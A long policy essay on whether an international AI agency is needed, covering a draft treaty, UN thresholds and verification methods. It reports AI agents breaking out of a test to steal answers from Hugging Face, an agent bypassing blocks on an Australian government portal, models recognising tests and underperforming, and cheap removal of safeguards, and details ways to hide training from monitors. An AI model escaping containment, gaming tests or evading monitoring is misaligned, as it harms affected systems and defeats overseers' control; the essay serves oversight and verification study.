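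Monitoring would begin with a search for existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, mandatory reports from owners, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The supply chain for new chips runs through few enough companies that inspectors could track them from the factory. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would have to tell whether they were training new models or running old ones. At first that would require continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later do some of the monitoring and allow fewer visits.

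The draft's most controversial article prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. This is because better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips in a garage could then train it in two weeks, and inspectors would have no right to know. Sudden advances are also possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold on its own. States would check on the researchers, an estimated thousands or tens of thousands of people, through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

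The IAEA has nothing quite like this. Its inspectors track nuclear material and equipment, and a physicist can think about bomb design without breaking any safeguards agreement. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less if AI systems did much of the research, which the leading developers are aiming for.

The draft leaves decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and the United States and China could also collect their own evidence about each other. This arrangement is closer to Cold War arms control than to the IAEA's 35-member Board, and the UN would have little control over it. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries have to agree in any case, and that a smaller council can change the rules faster.

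Other countries would join partly for security and partly for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Article I of the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, so a country that stayed out or left would not have that right. The NPT is much easier to leave, because a state can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, without having to give up its reactors. If a state or company worked towards superintelligence, members could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the work.

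The agreement has no fixed end date. The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Under the draft, the two governments with the most to gain from going ahead would at first judge whether these conditions had been met.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty has many drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over computing and researchers. On the risk of abuse, they reply that the present course is worse, since a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This persuades only those who already think superintelligence is near.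 If it is decades away, the treaty would give two governments control over the world's advanced computing now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. People who put the risk of extinction at a fraction of a percent will also think the drawbacks too great. They should still explain what level of risk would justify the treaty, because 10% is far above what most governments tolerate elsewhere.

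A more practical difficulty is the treaty's age. Its drafters judged in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it at once, but warned that better algorithms or a shift in how developers improve their models could weaken it. They added that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, states would need more invasive controls on running models as well as limits on training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did damage far short of catastrophe, but they did it after training, while running in a test. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two models above the proposed limit, both have public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and the draft allows this.

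## Have the conditions for a stronger body been met?

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended against an agency in 2024, but its final report said Member States might need to consider an institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". The report suggested three thresholds: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, a company or a state, and signs of emerging "superintelligence". It added that the systems of 2024 showed no such signs.

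The thresholds are less demanding than they may look, because crossing one would not create an agency or oblige governments to negotiate one. The members left the decision to open a formal process to Member States. The 20 countries that signed the September 2026 call asked for a similarly limited step when they proposed exploring a new institution. The control threshold also concerns something that may happen, so governments could invoke it before a disaster. But the members did not define "serious" or "concentrated", or say who would declare that AI had crossed a threshold. They only suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question.

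### Controlling and containing AI agents

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little human help, will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they had not. Current oversight also works poorly on models that behave well in training while keeping other aims, or that recognise when they are being tested. The panel added that having a person approve each step does not necessarily improve the results, and that nobody has yet defined "human oversight" in a measurable way.

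The panel published this a week before agents broke out of a test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, which it never meant to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the most the models could do, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents got around this barrier from 8 July. They were looking for the answers to the test, and worked out that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

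OpenAI had warnings before the agents got out. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the weakness it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before agents began to get out by another route. The company accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

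The Australian case did less damage but is more troubling in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June it got around blocks on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Qazinform's *AI agent hacks government website for first time*. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds totals rather than patients' records, and the government has found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

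Transluce, an independent research lab, found that OpenAI's agents had also probed three other sites for weaknesses in May and June while doing ordinary data-gathering tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). The agents seem to have failed at a university library in New Mexico and at Data USA, a public data project. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they got around the site's controls on automated visitors to fetch a file, though the file was public. This conflicts with the account of Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who had described the agent's dealings with the institute as authorised. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government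 website in June*.

Does any of this amount to "uncontrollable or uncontainable"? Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks people have exaggerated. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he says, "It was asked to do something, and it did it," and adds that the agent basically cheated. He is right that the agents did not rebel. But a containment system has to prevent escapes whatever their cause, and OpenAI had called its test environment "highly isolated".

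People did regain control, as Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. So nobody has yet built a system that its developer cannot switch off. But the control threshold is about the prospect of such systems, and the evidence for that prospect is much better than it was in 2024, when the advisory body could only say that it did not rule out AI escaping control. Governments now have documented cases of agents getting past barriers set up by their developers or by website owners, and the panel's September brief judged that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated case. The threshold has been met as written, but "prospect" is such a loose word that some experts would have said the same two years earlier.

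### Tracing an agent to its developer

In its first public notice of the breach, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had not identified the model behind the attack, according to a blog post by Willison. Its staff had by then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could see what the attacker had done, but not who was running it.

OpenAI supplied the name. While investigating the suspicious activity on its own network, it found exposed Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them, and concluded that the two cases were probably the same incident. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

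The Australian government found out the same way, but much later, when OpenAI sent a message to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The company says it learned of the incident only in August. Around mid-September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six examples that did not include the Australian intrusion, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable.

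Of the outside investigators, Transluce got furthest. Its researchers studied tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a public service for scanning web addresses. They linked the activity at two of the three sites directly to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, but did not establish a direct link for the third. They also found cruder requests from November 2025 that might have come from the same agents, though they were less confident about those. Users of the scanning service can make their requests private, so the public records may be incomplete.

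The traceability threshold has not been met, since both serious intrusions were eventually traced to OpenAI. But in each case the proof came from the company. Relying on the developer works if it keeps good logs, reads them and is willing to admit what it finds. It would not work for a criminal running a downloaded model on rented computers. The panel pointed out that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it or intervene when they misuse it. Investigators might recognise such a model from its behaviour but not know who was running it.

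The known cases are also a biased sample. If an AI agent broke into a system and nobody could trace it, investigators would probably record the intrusion as the work of an unknown hacker rather than as an AI incident. So the lack of confirmed untraceable agents is weak evidence that there are none.

### Signs of superintelligence

The advisory body did not define superintelligence. Under the draft treaty's definition, which covers all cognitive tasks, a model that is much better than people at mathematics but much worse at translation is not superintelligent. The advisory body's condition is easier to meet, because it mentions only qualities that "suggest the emergence" of superintelligence.

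Some results would have seemed like evidence of such qualities in 2024. The panel described models that found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Firefox's developers usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With help from advanced models, they fixed 423 in April 2026.

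Test scores rose quickly too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be difficult for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. These figures end in the spring, and models have improved a great deal since, especially in mathematics.

AI also helps build better AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75% of their new code. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel warned that capabilities had already advanced since these experiments, so the results show the least that agents can do.

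But machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also listed weaknesses in factual accuracy, in handling physical systems and in long projects with many steps. Some of these weaknesses are shrinking, but in the studies the panel cited, the gap between major and neglected languages was not narrowing.

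Tests can overstate a model's abilities if it has memorised published answers, and understate them if it recognises that it is being tested. The panel warned that models might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either on instruction or by themselves, so a low score on such a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

No AI system is superintelligent at everything. But the advisory body's remark that there were no signs of superintelligence is out of date, because models now outperform specialists at some very important tasks, including finding software flaws. A treaty that used the word "superintelligence" would also need to define it, because US officials now apply it to all AI.

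### What "more concentrated" means

The advisory body could have meant that a few companies and countries hold the dangerous systems, or that the danger comes from a few identifiable kinds of AI rather than from thousands of everyday uses. The available figures measure how much a few countries and companies dominate AI.

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In 2025, by the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML has at least 80% of the world market in the most advanced lithography machines, as do TSMC in leading-edge chip production and Nvidia in AI chip design.

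The ranking of clusters leaves out any that their owners have kept secret, and it shows where the machines are, not who rents them. It is also a snapshot, and AI was already very concentrated when the advisory body wrote, so the panel's numbers don't establish that concentration has increased since.

Concentration does make an agency easier to run, at least technically. Inspectors would have only a few dozen large sites and a handful of companies to cover, and anyone training a frontier model has to buy from the same few suppliers. Concentration also makes an agency more useful to everyone else. The companies decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and the panel found that nobody outside checks the thresholds they use. Other governments, such as Kenya's and Australia's, bear some of the risk of those decisions but have no part in making them.

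But the same figures support the argument for leaving the matter to two governments. If 90% of the computing power is in the United States and China, a deal between them could cover most frontier training without any agency. Concentration makes inspection simpler, but it also makes an agency harder to negotiate, because either country could weaken it by staying out.

Dangerous abilities are less concentrated than the ability to build the strongest model. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said that breaches like the one at Hugging Face were possible with technology available well beyond the frontier labs, and that his company did not "even have to use the latest models". Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reported that Chinese models with publicly available weights were close to the best American ones. An agency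 that watched only the largest developers would see new abilities when they first appeared, but would miss most of the people using them a year later.

### Warnings or manageable accidents

People who think national governments can cope have a decent case. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, its datasets or its software supply chain. Marles described the impact in Australia as relatively minor. According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity at Hugging Face as unsafe, so the test was not typical of how customers use its models. After the breach, OpenAI imposed stricter controls that slowed its research.

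National institutions also responded, without needing the UN. Australia set up a task force that includes its signals intelligence agency and its AI safety institute, and will consider whether to involve the federal police. Two members of the US Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

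Those who think AI has crossed the thresholds focus more on what failed than on the damage. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and the AI's developer noticed it six days after it had ended. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that laboratories and government evaluators need ways to contain and monitor escaping AI and to warn the people affected, and that "none exist today". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. The escaped model stole the answers to a test, but a stronger one that got out in the same way might do more.

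The argument for relying on national law is stronger for the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident than for the Australian one. Both companies are American, so American law could set rules for the developer and protect the victim. Australia, however, had to wait for a foreign company to tell it what had happened. That is a good argument for a duty to notify foreign governments by a deadline. It is a weaker argument for inspectors, because they would look for secret data centres or forbidden training runs, and this incident involved a known company testing a known model. The case for inspection depends on expecting something worse than what happened in 2026.

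The advisory body did expect that possibility, warning that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity mean that "waiting for a threat to emerge" may leave any response too late. Its interim report allowed more than 36 months to set up monitoring and verification. If governments had begun in January 2027, the system would not be ready before 2030. By then, the software tasks that agents can complete would be about 35 to 500 times longer if the trend the panel cited continued. At the launch of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

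Taken alone, this argument would justify a new institution for every danger that someone can imagine, since any of them might arrive too quickly for governments to respond. Governments cannot build that many institutions, but they can agree in advance on what evidence would make them act, and scale their response to its strength.

### How to write a trigger

A trigger is an agreed sign that obliges governments to consider or adopt stronger powers. To be usable, it needs a measurable quantity, a person or organisation to measure it, a consequence, and an estimate of the harm a false alarm would do. The advisory body's thresholds have none of these. The body named risk thresholds as an early priority for the policy dialogue, but they were not among the dialogue's main themes in Geneva in 2026.

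The American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report a short list of events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The list includes ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitoring. These criteria are more precise than "the prospect of uncontainable systems", but the duty applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a structured test, so the bill as drafted would not clearly have required anyone to report the incident, even though its sponsors cited it as a reason for the law.

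Suppose instead that states agreed on this trigger:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The number of incidents in any 12 months in which an AI agent enters a non-public part of somebody else's computer system without permission, and its operator takes more than 72 hours to notice |
| Who measures it | The system's owner and the agent's operator each report to a national AI safety institute, and institutes from two other countries confirm the facts |
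| What follows | After one incident, all Member States receive a notice within a week. After three, governments hold an emergency session within 30 days to decide whether to open talks on stronger powers |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary notice, or an unnecessary meeting |

The 72-hour condition is meant to separate a loss of control from an ordinary mistake. An agent that enters the wrong server is a nuisance if its operator is watching and stops it, but the panel is worried about one that does so for a week without its operator noticing.

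Two incidents in 2026 meet the trigger, which means two notices but no emergency session. The Medicare portal counts because the agent reached non-public files in June and OpenAI did not know until August. Hugging Face counts because the intrusion began on 11 July and OpenAI noticed on 19 July. The attempts at the New Mexico library and Data USA don't count because there is no evidence that the agents got in. The health institute doesn't count either, because its file was public.

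There may have been a third. OpenAI (2026) said in its updates on the breach that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services during other evaluations. If any of those cases involved private data and went unnoticed for more than three days, governments would have had to meet. Only OpenAI has the records that would show whether any did, so the foreign institutes would need a right to see them.

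Another weakness is that the notice period starts only when someone reports an incident, so Australia's notice would have gone out in mid-September, a week after OpenAI's message. If operators also had to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, other governments would have heard in August or at the beginning of September. Neither rule would help if an operator never looked for incidents.

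Is three the right number? Nobody can calculate it, but states can compare the costs of the two possible errors. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and B the harm that acting would prevent if the alarm is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Governments can act on weaker evidence when the response costs less. To use invented figures, if an emergency session cost $2 million and could prevent $1 billion in damage from a real danger, governments should meet whenever the chance that the danger is real is above about 0.2%. If a pause in frontier training cost $5 billion and could prevent $20 billion in damage, they would need to be at least 25% sure. Matching the evidence required to the cost of the response would also heed the advisory body's warning about delay without treating every incident as an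 emergency.

Governments would do best to set the incident thresholds before they know whose company will cross them. Once an American or Chinese developer has had two incidents, its government has an obvious reason to argue for a threshold of four. Reporting could also suffer if a single report could lead to an expensive ban. Operators would have a reason to call an intrusion a test, and victims might stay quiet to protect their reputations.

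An incident count can rise only after an agent has escaped, so a trigger based on capability could work earlier. Governments might agree to meet when any model succeeds in, say, half of its attempts to break out of a standard test environment, with several national institutes running the test. They should not treat a low score as proof of safety, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform.

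## Can an international body verify compliance?

An agreement on AI could limit how much compute a developer uses, forbid models with certain abilities, or make companies follow safety procedures. Inspectors would need different evidence for each. They could already check large amounts of compute at sites a state has declared, and satellites could find most large undeclared sites that the state was not trying hard to hide. Small sites are much harder to find. No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and what inspectors learn about a company's conduct depends mostly on how much access they get.

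### Tracking chips

Frontier developers depend on a few suppliers for memory as well as chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Because there are so few suppliers, an inspectorate could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it through every sale until it is scrapped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 methods of control and rates such a registry "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no new science.

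Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

A registry also can't show that a chip is still where its owner says it is. Servers in known places could check by sending the chip a cryptographic challenge and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little about chips in a warehouse or on a ship.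 They also suggest asking owners to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who had smuggled them abroad would struggle to do.

Inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the registry, but they can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers, and that one posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

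### Finding sites that nobody has declared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates satellite monitoring, which doesn't need permission from the country being watched, from inspections, which the suspected state must approve, and from methods that need rules about hardware.

A data centre is recognisable mostly by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt (MW) site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers or large chillers look odd on a building that small. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts (kW), the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one trial that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a classifier working from satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence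 agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also use a lot of power day and night.

A government that wanted to hide a large site could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. An underwater data centre would also be hard to find through inspections or satellite images, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that nobody could rule it out.

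### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 from 2022 can do. A developer uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, the run draws 45 MW. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW.

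Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, or about 6.6 times (1.6⁴) over four years. The table applies that improvement to a 2026 chip and assumes that it still uses 1.4 kW. If the chip used twice as much power and ran twice as fast, the developer would need half as many chips but the same number of megawatts. The last column shows the figures for a developer that trains for 360 days.

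| Size of training run | 2022 chips, 90 days | 2026 chips, 90 days | 2026 chips, 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 4,900 chips, 7 MW | 1,200 chips, 1.7 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 chips, 450 kW | 49 chips, 70 kW | 12 chips, 17 kW |

Satellites would very probably find the 45 MW site. At 7 MW, the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, so inspectors would need sales records, a whistleblower or a tip from the electricity company. At 1.7 MW, it would look like an ordinary commercial building. The smallest case has 12 chips and uses about as much power as seven electric kettles. Those chips would match about 80 H100s, five times what the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, but only sales records would reveal them.

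A limit of 10²⁶ operations can only just be enforced against a developer in a hurry, and enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips went. A million untraced chips as fast as an H100 could do about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

### What declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power and network traffic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites another test, in which software that read the chips' own counters recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. But accuracy on the hardest workloads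 fell to between 43% and 87% when they were disguised.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect disguised training with a power meter that the operator does not control. About once a second, the chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers uses power irregularly. Because the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, the researchers used a sonar technique for tracking a drifting signal.

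In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them. The researchers then tried eight ways to hide training, and only varying the chips' workload enormously from cycle to cycle worked. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, so an operator hiding a run this way would need two to four times as many chips or much more time.

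False alarms matter as much as detections. A 1% false-alarm rate for every five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. The day-long version, with a rate of 0.1%, would produce one every two days across 500 sites, which inspectors could probably handle. But other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility.

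Checks built into chips could be more precise, but they are further away. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. One proposal would add a sealed processor to each chip that counts operations and erases its secret keys if somebody opens it. Ansari sorts the main methods as follows:

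| Readiness | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data | Need access or cooperation, or can't tell AI from other computing |
| Engineering needed | Chip registry, location checks by timed reply, identity checks on cloud customers | Old chips, and customers who split work between providers |
| Research needed | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in hardware | No working version that would resist a government |
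| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically | No prototype |

The methods a treaty needs most are mainly in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip checks, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If companies started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the checks everywhere.

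No chip can be completely safe from a government with a good laboratory, but taking chips apart one by one is impractical when a data centre holds thousands. A greater danger is that a state could insert a secret weakness while the chips are being made. Ansari proposes that tampering should leave traces, the standard nuclear inspectors use for their seals. Experts disagree widely about hardware checks between rival states. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

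### Cheaper training, copied weights and later improvements

A limit on compute works only if compute is a good guide to danger, and it is becoming a less reliable guide. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for an equally capable model about threefold a year, and chips become 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed falls almost fivefold a year. The 7 MW run in the table would then need about 1.4 MW after one year and 0.3 MW after two.

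Developers can also improve a model after the training that the limit covers. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main run. A company could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Or it could run an existing model for longer on each question, which requires no further training.

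Inspectors who monitor electricity use would not detect someone removing the safeguards from a downloaded model, because the main training run is already done and removing safeguards is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a model that OpenAI sold only as an online service, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20.

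Training may also spread across many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, and in one case the computers synchronised only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. But a developer could split one large training run between cloud companies so that none of them saw enough of it to report it.

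One response is to set a low limit on training compute and keep lowering it. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range that suggests nobody knows where the danger starts. Scher and colleagues would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations and ban some research. None of these limits would catch the twenty-cent fine-tuning. Gomes would let model weights circulate and build the checks into the chips that run them, but this would not cover chips that people already own.

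The case for compute limits is more convincing if it claims only that they help inspectors track the largest training runs. These runs usually reach new abilities first, and their compute has doubled about every six months for a decade, so they are likely to stay detectable even as older runs become hard to detect. By watching only the largest runs, inspectors could at least warn governments what smaller developers would soon be able to do.

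### Testing what a model can do

An inspector can weigh plutonium without understanding bomb design, and its weight doesn't change when the inspector is present. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the comparison between nuclear and AI inspection fails for this reason. An AI model's abilities can't be weighed, so examiners have to get the model to demonstrate them. This is harder when models recognise that they are being tested, which they did with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites.

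A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice network, it clearly can. If it fails, the examiners may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have held back. Examining the model's internal workings doesn't resolve this uncertainty either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the available techniques could not reliably verify those workings to other parties.

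Rost adds that examiners may need to be as capable as the model. This is true of some abilities but not all. An examiner can confirm that a model has broken into a computer system without knowing how to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute has documented models completing cybersecurity tasks that would normally need a professional with ten years' experience. Judging whether a model's design for a new biological virus would work is much harder, because the obvious test would be to build the virus.

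Examiners who have a model's weights can briefly train a copy on the task being tested, which tends to bring out abilities that questions alone miss. Institutes in several countries can also test the same model independently, so that one team's mistake or political loyalty matters less. Neither method gives certainty, so an agreement could require precautions for every model above a certain size, and stricter ones for any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing.

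Britain's institute also shows how much verification depends on legal powers. It tests models only when companies agree, and it can't block a release. According to Rost, if a company refuses to let it test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

### Checking safety rules inside a company

Some rules require a company to do something, such as test every model before release or stop a run when a monitoring tool raises an alarm. These actions leave records, so an auditor can check whether a test was run without having to understand the model, but the company writes those records.

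In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. As part of this, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", report incidents and help to assess models during training. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about its cyber test on 27 June, such a team could have asked why the run was continuing, but it might also have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff.

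American companies have accepted a weaker form of verification. Under a voluntary agreement with Trump in late September, they will work with "independent auditors" who assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). A dangerous system could pass that assessment if it worked as intended.

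Chinese regulators have legal powers, which their American counterparts lack, to inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service offered to the public. But the rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role during development, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Recent Chinese guidance mentions the risk of models deceiving evaluators or escaping from test environments, and calls for developers to check safety during training. An international inspectorate would therefore find some shared concerns in the two countries, but neither has a law that would let its inspectors stay in a laboratory.

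Companies also change their models often, so a model that evaluators approved in March may behave differently by May. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them, and only changes outside that plan need a new review. An AI inspectorate could do the same, although changes to a device that reads X-rays are much easier to describe in advance than changes to a general-purpose model.

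Whistleblowers can strengthen verification at little cost. A single employee can reveal a skipped test that an auditor would take months to find. Whistleblowers help much less in countries where they could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

### Inspection that reveals only compliance

The access most useful to inspectors is also the riskiest for the company or state that grants it. An inspector who can read training code could take the developer's best ideas back to a rival, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that even a data centre's location or capacity might reveal strategic secrets. Most governments would not accept inspections of their military computing that carried these risks.

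Cryptography could partly solve the verification problem. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. A developer could in principle use them to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without showing anyone the model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for checking an operator's account of its computations without showing inspectors the data. The device sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and computes hashes of everything that passes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and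 the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data match the hashes and repeat the computation to see whether the operator described it correctly. The inspectors then receive the result of these checks.

Random checks are efficient because a cheat doesn't know which records the inspectors will choose. If an operator misreports a fraction *f* of the records, *k* checks catch at least one false record with probability

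1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one false one 96% of the time, however many records there are. Neither side has to trust the other's computers. The cable carrying hashes to the inspectors passes through a simple optical splitter, so the operator can see that nothing else is being sent.

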